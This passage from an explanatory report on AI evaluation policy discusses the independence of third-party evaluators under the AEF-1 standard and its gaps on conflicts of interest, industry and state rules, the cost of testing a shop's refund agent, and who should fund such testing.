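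Charnock and colleagues recommend that an agreement between an evaluator and a developer settle access, the handling of sensitive information, conflicts of interest and legal protection. They warn that an evaluation loses credibility if the developer has too much control over the evaluator's notes and records. Legal protection matters most to uninvited testers. Adan and colleagues point out that researchers who probe models risk legal threats and loss of access, and that some have called for a "safe harbour" to protect them.

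### Standards for independent evaluation

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve organisations that test AI systems, has written a standard for such arrangements, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, with an accompanying checklist. The *Governance* page of Transluce, the nonprofit that founded and chairs the Forum, dates the standard to December 2025. METR's staff contributed to it, and METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes it as covering independence, access and transparency. The evaluators who wrote these rules for their own field know the practical obstacles well, but they also have an interest in rules they can already meet.

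*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes several of the requirements on independence and argues that they leave large gaps. Under these requirements, the company that provides the system must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any stake that a competitor of the company holds in the evaluator. It must also state whether anyone working on the evaluation is also employed by the company or a direct competitor.

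| Matter | AEF-1, according to Bak-Coleman | Practice elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Past jobs and consulting | The employment question covers only simultaneous work | The journal *PNAS* counts interests from the previous 48 months |
| Job offers from the company | No specific question | |
| Control by a competitor | Ownership must be disclosed, but no explicit ban on control | US heart associations bar panel members with ties to a competing product from voting on the advice it affects |
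| Hope of future access | No safeguard | |
| Donors with stakes in AI companies | No disclosure required | |

Some of these gaps have already appeared in real assessments. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, reports that one evaluator on METR's Anthropic assessment was discussing a job with Anthropic, while the checklist correctly recorded that nobody worked for both organisations. Someone who had recently worked at OpenAI also worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, and the report's checklist doesn't mention the earlier job. The paper also criticises the Forum's members for their funding and staff ties to the industry.

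None of these cases shows that a tie changed a finding. For the job talks, Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures, so METR seems to have told readers more than the checklist required. Few people can test advanced AI, and a ban on everyone who has worked at an AI company would exclude many of the most skilled. Disclosing the past four years' employment would take little effort, though, and would let readers judge for themselves.

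AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) goes further. This open letter, published in September, calls for evaluators who work inside AI companies to have full editorial control and rules out payment that depends on their findings. It also says that no leading AI company should own or govern such an evaluator or have other significant business with it. Because this covers all leading AI companies, not only the one under evaluation, it would close part of the gap on competitors, although a small shareholding might still be allowed. The letter also asks companies to invite several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements. It is a public appeal, so companies can choose whether to follow it.

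The industry's own guidance leaves developers more freedom. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from an association of leading AI developers, treats outside assessment as a supplement to internal testing, to be used "where appropriate". Governments have begun to set rules, mostly for the gravest risks. Kalkar and colleagues note that Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from 2028. California will certify evaluators that demonstrate expertise and independence, but it doesn't require anyone to hire them. Neither law would require the developer of a refund agent to have it tested by outsiders.

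### Cost and who should pay

The shop's trial of 800 dealings would cost about $11,000, less than a quarter of the monthly losses in the example. This assumes that each dealing takes 15 minutes of a participant's time at $25 an hour, ten minutes of a grader's time at $40 an hour, and $1 of computing. The trial would cost more if it used skilled attackers or tested an agent that works for days on a single task.

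Testers can save money by choosing carefully what to test. Hardy and colleagues estimate that the Princeton leaderboard's nine benchmarks, which cost more than $47,000 to run in full, could rank models about as reliably for $19,000 with a more balanced choice of tasks. UK AISI reports that the French evaluation institute advises testers with limited resources to first work out which decision the result will inform. For the shop, that means checking whether any plausible result would change its decision. If it would require human approval for large refunds whatever the result, it can skip the most expensive attacks. Kalkar and colleagues argue that only some uses need an independent evaluation. For example, a model may need one for screening job applicants but not for drafting emails.

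Funding is the harder problem. A developer that hires its own tester can hire a different one next time, which gives the tester a reason to please the developer. Charities have funded some testing instead, but Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* considers their support too small and unpredictable. It proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help to start. No tester would then depend on one company's goodwill. But the companies all gain if AI products look safe, so a fund they jointly control could still favour lenient testers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) instead proposes a separate body to handle both funding and accreditation.

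Someone other than the funder should choose the testers and decide whether they have done the work. For a product like the refund agent, customers could also fund the trial. Ten shops splitting the cost would pay about $1,100 each. Unlike the developer or a newspaper, they would lose money if the result were wrong in either direction. Each shop could then weight the same four failure rates by its own mix of users.
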